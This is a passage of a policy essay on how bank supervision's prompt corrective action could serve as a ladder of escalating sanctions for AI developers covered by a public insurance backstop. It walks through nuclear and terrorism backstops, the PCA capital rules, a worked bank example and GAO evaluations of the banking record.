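# Escalating sanctions for AI developers under a public insurance backstop: what bank supervision's prompt corrective action offers

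## Why a public backstop needs sanctions short of expulsion

A public backstop is a government promise to pay catastrophic losses above what companies, their insurers and their industry can bear. The United States has backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and since 2024 several writers have proposed one for the developers of the most capable AI models. A developer would accept safety, security or reporting duties (the backstop conditions) in return for the cover. The simplest penalty for breaching a condition is exclusion from the backstop.

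Bank supervision offers another model. Since 1991 US law has required supervisors to restrict a weakening bank in fixed steps before it fails, under rules called prompt corrective action (PCA). A similar ladder of published sanctions, growing more severe as a breach worsens or continues, might discipline an AI developer without expelling it from the scheme. No published proposal appears to apply PCA to an AI backstop, so any such ladder would for now have to be adapted from the banking rules.

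### How the layers stack

A public backstop is the last layer of cover for a loss, and each layer pays only when the one before it has run out. The developer bears the first part of the loss itself, which is called the retention. Private insurance pays next, then a pool that the whole industry funds, and finally the state.

The usual example of a public backstop is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the Act's first layer at about $500 million, covered by insurers, and its second at about $13 billion, owed collectively by nuclear operators. The operators pay the second layer through retrospective assessments, which they owe only after an accident, whichever plant had it. An accident causing $20 billion of damage would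 exhaust both layers and leave about $6.5 billion uncovered. Public payment of that remainder is not guaranteed, because for large reactors the Act caps liability at the sum of the first two layers and commits Congress only to decide on further compensation.

Collective assessment gives every operator a financial reason to care how other operators run their plants. The fees the government charges for its own indemnity have done much less for safety. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government set these fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully.

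The terrorism programme, which dates from 2002, works differently. According to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), each insurer first pays a deductible set as a percentage of its premiums. Above a threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below limits set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial policies. Trout and colleagues call this a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. They prefer the nuclear structure for AI because it uses private money before public money.

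### What the AI proposals would ask of developers

The case for a backstop starts with the shortage of private cover. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026 that ran in Hindustan Times. The report also describes calls from some industry officials for a federal liability backstop. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

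Gregory Allen sets out one of the fuller plans in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written in 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen wants Congress to prepare a Price-Anderson-style backstop but hold it back until a national incident database has produced some loss data. The statute would define in advance which failures of an AI model count, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies the event. In return for the backstop itself, he asks developers mainly for money, since they would keep a stake in every loss below the federal layer. He recommends separately that licensed private bodies verify AI systems against measurable standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, paid for the research.

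CSIS also gives sizes for the AI layers, roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and credits them to Trout and colleagues. But their text gives $500 million and $13 billion as figures for nuclear power, and a note on their diagram of an AI coverage tower says the proportions are illustrative. The AI amounts are therefore best read as an order of magnitude. Allen regards them as less important than the rule that federal money sits above industry money.

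Trout and colleagues argue more explicitly that a government that commits to a backstop before a disaster can demand something in return, and they list security requirements, transparency mandates and premium contributions. The government could also provide something no private evaluator could produce, such as summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and they call their discussion of catastrophe cover preliminary.

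*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool above it for recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. Oversight would work through "adaptive eligibility criteria", which are requirements for cover that can change with the technology. Eligibility is a natural tool for an insurance scheme, but under eligibility rules alone a developer either qualifies or does not. Trout's 2024 proposal would compel more. Every developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk that surveyed experts assign to it.

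All of these schemes involve money, and some also impose duties of conduct. But neither Allen's recommendation nor Trout and colleagues' survey of backstops specifies what should happen to a developer that takes the cover and then breaks the conditions.

As of late 2026, no bill or federal programme for an AI backstop appears to exist. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reports that the backstop bill now in Congress would renew the terrorism programme for seven years beyond its expiry at the end of 2027. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a terrorism-style backstop for AI has the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet hit many policyholders at once and forced the government to act.

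Proposals in Washington have focused on other tools. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

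The White House has meanwhile moved away from penalties. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported in November that the president's AI task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report critical incidents. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. The account rests on one unnamed official, but the concern behind it applies to any backstop. A supervisor that learns of breaches mainly from the firms themselves may hear about fewer of them if each report can lead to a penalty.

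### What exclusion would do

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, pays a backstop premium of $300 million a year and bears a retention of $500 million. It also has a new release worth $500 million a month. All of these figures are invented. The premium is 0.5% of revenue and the retention is about three days of sales, while delaying the release by one month would cost as much as the entire retention.

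Suppose a developer hides a serious security failure and the supervisor (the public body that runs the backstop) expels it. The result depends on whether the law lets developers operate without cover.

If the supervisor expels a developer, the developer carries on operating. It stops paying $300 million a year, and the industry pool loses a contributor. It also no longer owes the supervisor audits, incident reports or security measures, because it owed them in exchange for the cover. Customers keep running its existing models, which may still have the failure that caused the expulsion. The supervisor has no smaller sanction left to use because it has already used its largest.

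Expulsion may hurt victims most. A catastrophe that did $200 billion of damage would cost more than three years of the developer's revenue, and the developer could not pay it all. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages it may owe and so is less deterred by them. The backstop exists to cover what the developer cannot pay, and expulsion removes that cover from the customers and bystanders of a firm that the supervisor has just found to be unsafe.

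Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from the victims of a major disaster, or to let a critical industry collapse, so they are implicit insurers whether or not a formal programme exists. On that view, excluding a developer from the backstop ends its premiums and the conditions on its cover but leaves much of the public's exposure in place.

If the law requires AI developers to carry insurance, excluding one from cover amounts to shutting it down. CSIS describes how this worked on Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off access to it, most of the world's tankers could no longer carry Iranian crude. Exclusion may suit a developer that has lost control of a dangerous model, but it is too severe for a late incident report or an overdue audit, and it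 would also cut off every business that relies on the developer's models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrow insurance mandate for frontier developers, but calls a complete halt to AI development for lack of available insurance a "pyrrhic victory". The remark is about unavailable insurance rather than misconduct, but a halt does the same kind of harm in either case.

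Exclusion keeps the worst risks out of a pool that careful firms have to fund. It could also hurt a developer well before any accident, because insurance helps reassure investors and regulators. Hindustan Times reports that this is partly why insurers already sell AI companies policies that cover far less than the potential loss. A developer preparing to sell shares would not want to announce that the government had expelled it. These are good reasons to keep exclusion as a last step, but the backstop would still need a response to ordinary breaches, and a threat to expel a very large developer might not be believed.

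### The same problem in deposit insurance

American bank supervisors faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. Savings institutions took deposits insured by a federal fund and lent the money mainly for house purchases. Many became insolvent, meaning that they owed more than their assets were worth. Insured depositors had little reason to rush to withdraw their money, as uninsured creditors would have done, and supervisors let many insolvent institutions stay open. A supervisor's decision not to act against a firm that has breached its limits is called forbearance.

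An invented example shows why the losses grew. A savings institution owes its insured depositors $100 million and holds assets worth $95 million. The owners' stake is gone, and closing the institution today would cost the insurer $5 million. Its managers can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. A sound firm would refuse, because the gamble loses $5 million on average. But if it succeeds, assets rise to $115 million and the owners have a stake of $15 million again. If it fails, assets fall to $65 million and the insurer owes $35 million. On average, the owners gain $7.5 million, while the insurer's expected cost rises from $5 million to $17.5 million.

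Forbearance thus increases moral hazard. It also tempts supervisors, because closing an institution reveals the loss immediately, while the official who ordered the closure is in office, whereas waiting delays that and gives the institution a chance to recover.

A backstopped AI developer has a weaker form of the incentive that the owners of an insolvent lender had. Once losses exceed the private layers, the hypothetical developer pays no more directly for a $100 billion disaster than for a $50 billion one, so it gains little from precautions that only reduce the severity of the worst disasters. Unlike those owners, it still has reason to be careful because it has a reputation and future business to protect.

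Commercial banks were in trouble as well. More than 1,600 banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) closed or needed its financial help in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the period. Part of the problem was that supervisors were examining banks less often. Federal and state agencies cut their examiners from 7,165 to 6,132 between 1979 and 1984 because they believed computer analysis of banks' reports could replace many visits. The average gap between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986, and for the banks with the best ratings it more than doubled, to 845 days. The number of problem banks rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985. Some of the banks that became problem banks had previously held high ratings.

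Economists including George Benston and George Kaufman concluded that supervisors should have less discretion and act sooner. They proposed that the law set a series of levels for a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Supervisors would have to tighten restrictions as the bank fell below each level, and close it while it still had some capital. If the institution in the example had closed when its assets were still worth $101 million, its depositors could have been paid in full from those assets, without drawing on the insurer.

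Congress adopted the core of this idea in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which created PCA. A bank on the lower steps faces restrictions, but its depositors stay insured, so the supervisor can put pressure on the owners without putting depositors at risk. The Act also restored regular on-site examinations, requiring one every year for each bank, or at least every 18 months for small banks in good condition.

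## How the banking ladder works, step by step

Under section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code, the purpose of PCA is to resolve the problems of insured banks at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, from which the FDIC pays depositors when a bank fails. The section requires both the FDIC, as insurer, and each bank's federal supervisor to act. The federal supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC for state-chartered banks.

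Congress wrote the sanctions into the statute and left supervisors to set most of the trigger levels by regulation. Prompt corrective action adds to the supervisors' older powers. A supervisor worried about a bank can still fine it, or order it to stop a practice, while its capital is high.

### The ratios and the five categories

Supervisors measure a bank's capital in three ways. Common equity tier 1 capital consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 capital adds certain preferred shares that the bank never has to redeem. Total capital also includes weaker items, such as subordinated debt, which the bank repays only after its other debts, and some reserves against bad loans.

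The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by the bank's average total assets, so every dollar of assets counts equally. The risk-based ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. An ordinary business loan usually counts in full, a qualifying loan on an apartment building counts at 50%, and a US Treasury bond counts at zero. For the lowest category, supervisors look only at tangible equity, which is tier 1 capital plus any permanent preferred shares that tier 1 leaves out.

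The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the OCC's regulation in the government's online code, as it stood in June 2026.

| Category | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets | Common equity tier 1 to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | All four, and no order to hold a specific level of capital |
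| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | All four |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Any one |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Any one |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less |

The statute requires the last figure to be at least 2% of total assets and, subject to that floor, no more than 65% of the minimum leverage ratio. With today's minimum of 4%, the supervisors could have picked anything from 2% to 2.6%, and they chose 2%.

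A recent change loosened the requirements for the top category. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, which includes off-balance-sheet exposures, and they become undercapitalized if it falls below 3%. Banks owned by the most systemically important groups used to need 6% to count as well capitalized. According to OCC's *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025), supervisors removed that test from PCA from April 2026 and replaced it with a buffer of up to one percentage point above the 3% minimum. A bank that falls into the buffer faces increasingly strict limits on dividends and some bonuses, but its PCA category no longer changes.

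The other change concerns banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which may choose a simpler test based on the leverage ratio alone. Banks that pass it are treated as meeting all the ratios for a well capitalized bank. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that supervisors cut the required ratio from 9% to 8%. They also let a bank that temporarily falls short stay in the scheme for four quarters instead of two, up to a total of eight quarters in five years. These changes did not alter the thresholds for the three undercapitalized categories.

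A bank enters a category on the day it has notice of it. This is usually the due date of its quarterly financial report, the Call Report. Notice can also come from a final examination report or a letter from the supervisor. If something happens between reports that would put a national bank in a lower category, the bank has 15 days to tell the OCC. The automatic sanctions apply as soon as the bank has notice, without further order.

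### Limits that start automatically

Even a strong bank cannot pay a dividend or buy back shares if the payment would leave it undercapitalized. The same rule covers management fees to a company or person that controls the bank. Supervisors can permit a buyback if the bank issues at least as much new stock or debt at the same time and its financial condition improves as a result.

An adequately capitalized bank faces few other limits under PCA. According to *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the FDIC's enforcement manual, a separate law restricts the interest the bank may offer on deposits and its use of brokered deposits, which a middleman collects and places with the bank. The bank's deposit insurance premiums may also rise, since they depend partly on risk.

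The heavier limits begin when a bank becomes undercapitalized. Its average total assets may not grow from one quarter to the next. The bank also needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. Without the growth limit, a weak bank could collect more insured deposits and take the savings institution's gamble on a larger scale.

The bank then has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan. The plan must set out how the bank will become adequately capitalized, how much capital it will hold in each year, which activities it will carry on and how it will comply with the restrictions. The supervisor generally has 60 days to decide. It may accept the plan only if the assumptions are realistic, the plan is likely to succeed and the bank would not take appreciably more risk. Once the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may grow again if the growth fits the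 plan and the bank's tangible equity ratio is rising fast enough.

Every company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. It covers at most the lower of 5% of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalized and the capital the bank needs, at the time it breaks the plan, to meet its requirements. If several companies control the bank, the OCC can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they have invested, so the guarantee puts more of a parent company's money at risk.

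At this step, the supervisor must monitor the bank closely, check that the bank is following its plan and periodically review whether the restrictions are working. It may also impose any of the harsher sanctions described below if it decides they are necessary.

An undercapitalized bank faces the sanctions for a significantly undercapitalized bank if it misses the deadline for submitting its plan, if the supervisor rejects the plan, or if the bank fails to carry it out in any important respect. A bank can therefore face harsher sanctions without losing any more capital.

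### Sanctions the supervisor must choose from

Another automatic sanction restricts executive pay once a bank becomes significantly undercapitalized. The bank needs the supervisor's written approval to pay a senior executive a bonus, or to raise the executive's pay above its average for the 12 months before the bank became undercapitalized. The supervisor cannot give this approval if the bank has failed to submit an acceptable plan.

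The supervisor must then take at least one further action from a list in the statute. It can:

- require the bank to raise capital by selling shares or debt, or to merge with another institution if there are already legal grounds for closing it;
- restrict the bank's dealings with its affiliates, the other companies in its group;
- hold the interest it pays on deposits to the rates that prevail in its region;
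- make it shrink, or change or end any activity that is too risky;
- order a new election for the board, dismiss directors or senior executives, or require the bank to hire qualified ones;
- stop it from taking deposits from other banks;
- stop its holding company from paying dividends without the Federal Reserve's approval;
- make it sell or wind up a dangerous subsidiary, or make its parent sell an affiliate or the bank itself;
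- require anything else that it believes would work better.

The supervisor must take three of these actions unless it determines that doing so would not serve the purpose of PCA. These are forcing the bank to raise capital or merge, limiting its dealings with affiliates and capping its deposit rates. So the steps do not divide neatly into mandatory and discretionary ones. The pay limit applies automatically, these three actions apply by default, and the others are optional, though the supervisor may not choose to do nothing.

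Supervisors can dismiss a manager without proving that the manager caused the bank's trouble. According to the FDIC manual, they may remove an executive who has been unable to restore the bank's capital, so that the bank can hire someone better qualified. The power covers only people who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized, which protects new managers. A dismissed manager has 10 days to ask for reinstatement and must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

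### Closure within 90 days, with exceptions

A critically undercapitalized bank needs the FDIC's written approval for any major transaction outside its usual course of business, including expanding or selling assets. It also needs approval to lend for highly leveraged deals, change its accounting methods, amend its charter, pay excessive salaries or offer deposit rates well above the market. After 60 days it must stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt, unless the FDIC makes an exception.

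Within 90 days the supervisor must appoint a receiver, who takes over the failed bank and winds it up. If the FDIC agrees, the supervisor may instead appoint a conservator, who runs the bank to preserve it. The supervisor may also choose a different action if the FDIC agrees that it would work better and the supervisor records why. The FDIC's manual gives the example of an investor who is ready to recapitalize the bank and needs only regulatory approval.

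A decision to take other action lapses after 90 days. The supervisor must then appoint a receiver or conservator, or make a new decision and get the FDIC's agreement again. Even with renewals, the supervisor must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category. Depending on the date the bank entered the category, that quarter would end about 12 to 15 months later.

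Even that limit has a narrow exception. To qualify, the bank must have positive net worth, be in substantial compliance with a plan that has required steady improvement in its capital, be profitable or have sustainably rising earnings, and be reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the supervisor and the FDIC must also certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. Officials who want to keep such a bank open must therefore sign a prediction that may prove wrong.

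### Treating a bank as one category worse

A bank can have good capital ratios and still be badly run, so PCA lets supervisors treat it more strictly than its capital alone would require. They may do so if they find the bank in an unsafe or unsound condition, or if it has not corrected a less-than-satisfactory examination rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity.

Under PCA, the OCC can impose harsher restrictions on a bank for poor management. It can reclassify a well capitalized bank as adequately capitalized. It can require an adequately capitalized bank to obey some of the limits on undercapitalized banks, though not to submit a capital restoration plan. It can also subject an undercapitalized bank to the sanctions for significantly undercapitalized ones. But it may not reclassify a significantly undercapitalized bank as critically undercapitalized, so only the tangible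 equity ratio can start the 90-day clock. Supervisors can also close a bank on other legal grounds, such as concealing its records.

The bank first receives a notice with the supervisor's reasons. Under the FDIC's procedure, it normally has 14 days to reply and may ask for an informal hearing, which should begin within 30 days. The hearing officer makes a recommendation 20 days later, and the final decision must follow within 60 days of the close of the hearing record. This is slower than the automatic sanctions because whether a bank is unsafe is more open to dispute than whether a ratio has fallen below 4%.

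The OCC and FDIC have since defined an "unsafe or unsound practice" in regulation for the first time, effective November 2, 2026. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out two conditions. First, the conduct must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Second, it must either have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be likely to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Harm that is merely possible does not qualify. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

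The agencies argued that examiners had focused too much on policies, paperwork and other nonfinancial matters. Some commenters on the proposal replied that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2026). The agencies kept the word "likely" and declined to attach a percentage or time limit to it.

How far the definition will narrow reclassification is uncertain. The agencies wrote it for general supervision and a different enforcement law, while reclassification can rest on an uncorrected examination rating. If supervisors also apply the definition to reclassification, they will have less room to use PCA against a bank whose controls are weak but whose finances still look sound.

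The agencies also set a lower test for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct. An examiner may issue one when material harm could reasonably be expected under foreseeable conditions, or when the bank has broken a banking law. Failure to correct the problem does not by itself count as an unsafe practice. Examiners can therefore address many ordinary faults before stronger enforcement, but no further step follows automatically.

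### The separate standards of section 39

The 1991 Act also added section 39 to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. That section requires supervisors to set standards for how banks operate, including their internal controls, loan documentation, underwriting, growth and executive pay. These standards apply regardless of a bank's capital ratios.

Supervisors issued the main standards as guidelines, which weakened the sanction. A supervisor must demand a corrective plan if a bank breaches a standard in a regulation, but can choose whether to demand one if the standard is in a guideline. Under a guideline, the supervisor has to act only if it has asked for a plan and the bank fails to submit an acceptable one or carry it out. It must then order the bank to correct the fault, and it may restrict the bank's growth or require more capital. The Federal Register rule confirms that departing from the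 guidelines does not count as breaking a banking law, so a departure alone does not justify a matter requiring attention.

Section 39 is closer than the capital rules to most AI backstop conditions because it concerns conduct. It is also less automatic. Congress could set the response to a capital ratio in advance, but supervisors kept more discretion over standards that require judgment to apply.

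### Notice before a sanction and review after a failure

Before it imposes a discretionary sanction, the supervisor normally sends the bank a notice that it intends to issue a directive, which is a binding order. The notice states the bank's capital levels, the proposed measures and their proposed start dates. The bank has at least 14 days to explain why the measures are wrong or to suggest changes, although the supervisor can shorten this period. If the bank does not respond, this legally counts as consent.

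In an emergency, the supervisor can issue the directive first. The bank then has 14 days to appeal, and the supervisor has 60 days to consider it. The directive usually stays in force in the meantime. The supervisor can enforce a directive in federal court and fine the bank or individuals who help it disobey.

When a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised it must investigate why and whether the agency applied PCA properly. The threshold can rise to $75 million for a year when many failures are likely. The inspector general generally has six months to report. Anyone may request the report, and the agency cannot use the usual exemption for internal deliberations to withhold parts of it. For smaller losses, the inspector general reports twice a year on whether any deserves a closer look.

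### A $10 billion bank, quarter by quarter

A hypothetical national bank has $10 billion in total assets and $7.5 billion in risk-weighted assets, and both stay constant. At $10 billion, it is just too large for the simpler test for small banks. It has no preferred shares, so its common equity, tier 1 capital and tangible equity are equal. It also has $150 million of subordinated debt, which counts toward total capital. Over four quarters, it loses $510 million on its loans. Its report for each quarter is due about a month after the quarter ends.

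| Report due | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Tier 1 to risk-weighted assets | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Category | Main limits that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | $700 million | 7.0% | 9.3% | 11.3% | Well capitalized | No dividend that would leave it undercapitalized |
| April 30 | $580 million | 5.8% | 7.7% | 9.7% | Adequately capitalized | The same, plus limits on brokered deposits and deposit rates |
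| July 30 | $430 million | 4.3% | 5.7% | 7.7% | Undercapitalized | No dividends; limits on growth and expansion; restoration plan |
| October 30 | $290 million | 2.9% | 3.9% | 5.9% | Significantly undercapitalized | The July limits, plus limits on executive pay and at least one action from the list |
| January 30 | $190 million | 1.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% | Critically undercapitalized | All earlier limits, plus FDIC approval for major decisions; closure within 90 days |

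In April the bank's leverage ratio is still high enough for the top category, but two of its risk-based ratios are too low. PCA would let it pay a dividend of up to $130 million, because a larger one would leave it with less than the $450 million of tier 1 capital it needs to be adequately capitalized.

By July the bank is $20 million short of that amount. Its leverage ratio remains above 4%, but missing any one test is enough to make it undercapitalized. Its restoration plan is due on September 13, and the supervisor would normally have until November 12 to decide on it. In this example the supervisor accepts the plan on October 10. If the supervisor had taken until November 12, the bank would have fallen into the next category before getting a decision on the plan meant to prevent that.

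The October report shows a shortfall of $160 million, and the bank has broken its plan. The parent company's guarantee is capped at $500 million (5% of assets), so the parent owes the full shortfall. But it has little money apart from its stake in the bank and cannot pay, so the guarantee adds little to the bank's own resources.

On November 2 the supervisor sends notice that it intends to make the bank sell new shares, cap its deposit rates and restrict its dealings with affiliates. The bank has until November 16 to reply. It finds no buyer for the shares, and by the end of December its tangible equity has fallen to 1.9% of assets.

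The 90-day period starts on January 30, when the next report is due. Payments on the subordinated debt must stop on March 31. The supervisor must appoint a receiver by April 30, nine months after the bank became undercapitalized, unless it and the FDIC agree on another course. If they renewed that alternative every 90 days, the final test would cover January to March of the following year, the first quarter to begin at least 270 days after January 30. The bank could therefore stay open for 11 months after April 30 without meeting the conditions for the last exception.

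If the failure then cost the insurance fund more than $50 million, which is only 0.5% of the bank's assets, the inspector general would have to investigate how the supervisor handled it.

### What makes the steps hard to avoid

PCA uses numbers that outsiders can check. Banks' quarterly reports are public and the regulations define every ratio, so an analyst can usually work out a bank's category, even though the bank is normally not allowed to mention it in advertising. The supervisor does not have to prove wrongdoing before the automatic sanctions apply. But the numbers depend on how the bank values its own assets and may be months old by the time the supervisor responds.

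The law also binds the supervisor, which has to monitor the bank, rule on the plan, choose at least one serious sanction and eventually close the bank. The supervisor needs the FDIC's agreement to delay closure, so the agency whose fund would pay for the delay has a say. That check is weaker for state banks that the FDIC itself supervises, because the FDIC then makes both decisions.

Under PCA's deadlines, a supervisor can no longer practise forbearance simply by waiting, as it could in the 1980s. To wait beyond 90 days, it must write down its reasons, obtain the FDIC's agreement and do both again every 90 days. Officials can later be held responsible for each decision to delay.

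The owners know from the start that the last step is losing their bank. Unlike exclusion from an AI backstop, that step leaves insured depositors covered.

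## What the banking record shows

Supervisors have applied prompt corrective action since 1992. The fullest evidence on how it has worked comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO studied troubled banks just before the law passed, during a long boom, after the financial crisis that began in 2007, and after two large banks failed in 2023. It mostly found that supervisors took the steps the law required, but in the crisis those steps came too late to prevent heavy losses.

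### The evidence behind the 1991 law

Nine months before Congress passed the 1991 Act, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) assessed how supervisors had dealt with troubled banks. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used the strongest actions available, and did not improve when supervisors chose milder ones. GAO concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases.

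Supervisors told GAO that banks had run short of capital mainly because of bad assets, weak earnings or poor management. Yet the supervisors' orders had addressed the shortage rather than its causes. GAO proposed a "tripwire" system that would require supervisors to respond promptly and forcefully to each specified unsafe practice.

The comparison between strong and mild actions is weakened by the fact that supervisors chose which banks received each. If they reserved their strongest orders for banks whose owners could afford to comply, those banks might have recovered without them. If the strongest orders went to the weakest banks instead, the comparison understates how much the orders helped.

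Congress nearly enacted the tripwires. Section 39 originally required numerical standards for banks' asset quality and earnings. After complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the numbers in 1994 and let supervisors issue the standards as guidelines. That left capital as the only measure that required supervisors to act.

### Few tests in the boom years

GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) covers a period when the economy was strong and few banks or savings institutions got into trouble.

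| Banks and savings institutions | 1992 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| In one of the three undercapitalized categories | 1,235 | 14 |
| Leverage ratio above the well capitalized minimum | 84% | 94% |
| Leverage ratio at least double that minimum | 25% | 41% |
| Failures | 180 | 0 |

The 1992 figure of 1,235 probably overstates the number of institutions, because one that fell through two categories in the same year appears twice.

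Banks held more capital after PCA began, and many held far more than the rules required, as one would expect if they feared the sanctions. But profits were also high, and a bank that keeps its profits adds to its capital. The same Act brought more frequent examinations and risk-based insurance premiums, which could have had a similar effect. GAO attributed part of the improvement to the economy, and its figures do not show how much of the rest was due to PCA.

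Between 2001 and 2005, 157 institutions fell into one of the undercapitalized categories at least once. GAO examined the files of 24 and found that supervisors had used PCA on 18. Fifteen of those recovered, merged or closed without any loss to the insurance fund. The other three cost the fund $1 million, $5 million and $93 million. GAO did not choose the 24 to be representative, so the success rate may not hold for the rest.

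One success was a bank that GAO did not name because it was still open. It was significantly undercapitalized in March 2005. The Federal Reserve ordered it to submit a restoration plan, and it was well capitalized by September. Rock Hill Bank and Trust declined too quickly for the intermediate steps to work. It was well capitalized at the end of March 2002 and critically undercapitalized three months later. Another bank bought it within about two months.

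The $93 million loss came from Southern Pacific Bank, which had overstated its income and capital. Its reported capital never fell to the critical level, so the 90-day deadline for closing it never took effect.

In the six cases where supervisors did not use PCA, GAO agreed that it was unnecessary. One bank had missed a single ratio by 0.01% for one quarter. Another institution's leverage ratio dropped after it sold shares to more investors than it expected, presumably because the incoming money increased its assets before it counted as capital. Even an exact trigger like a capital ratio can produce false alarms that a supervisor has to recognize.

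Supervisors rarely used the parts of PCA that depend on judgment. Only the OCC had moved a bank into a lower category because of how it was run. The FDIC had dismissed managers under PCA six times, the OCC once, and the Federal Reserve never. Supervisors told GAO they preferred other tools, such as issuing cease-and-desist orders or persuading managers to resign. At least 15 of the 18 banks were under an enforcement action before they became undercapitalized.

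### The crisis of 2007 to 2010

More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and the end of 2010, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. The fund held about $51 billion at the start of 2007 and was about $21 billion in deficit by the end of 2009. These failures were the first hard test of prompt corrective action (PCA), and Congress asked GAO to report on the results.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked all 569 banks that entered the undercapitalized categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30 were still open and neither undercapitalized nor on the problem list.

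All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, even though early closure was meant to prevent such losses. Another 25 banks failed without ever officially becoming undercapitalized, and the median loss on them was 29.1%. GAO used a statistical model to allow for differences in the banks' financial condition before they failed. Losses at the banks that had gone through PCA were one to three percentage points lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

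The steps often followed one another too quickly to help. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Of the 270 banks, 108 skipped the first step and entered prompt corrective action as significantly or critically undercapitalized. A bank six months from failure could spend more than half of that time writing a restoration plan and waiting for approval.

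The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reviewed the same crisis in *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011). They studied 111 of the 489 banks that were undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, and 118 of the 679 problem banks that were not. They also drew on 120 of the reviews that an inspector general must write after a costly bank failure.

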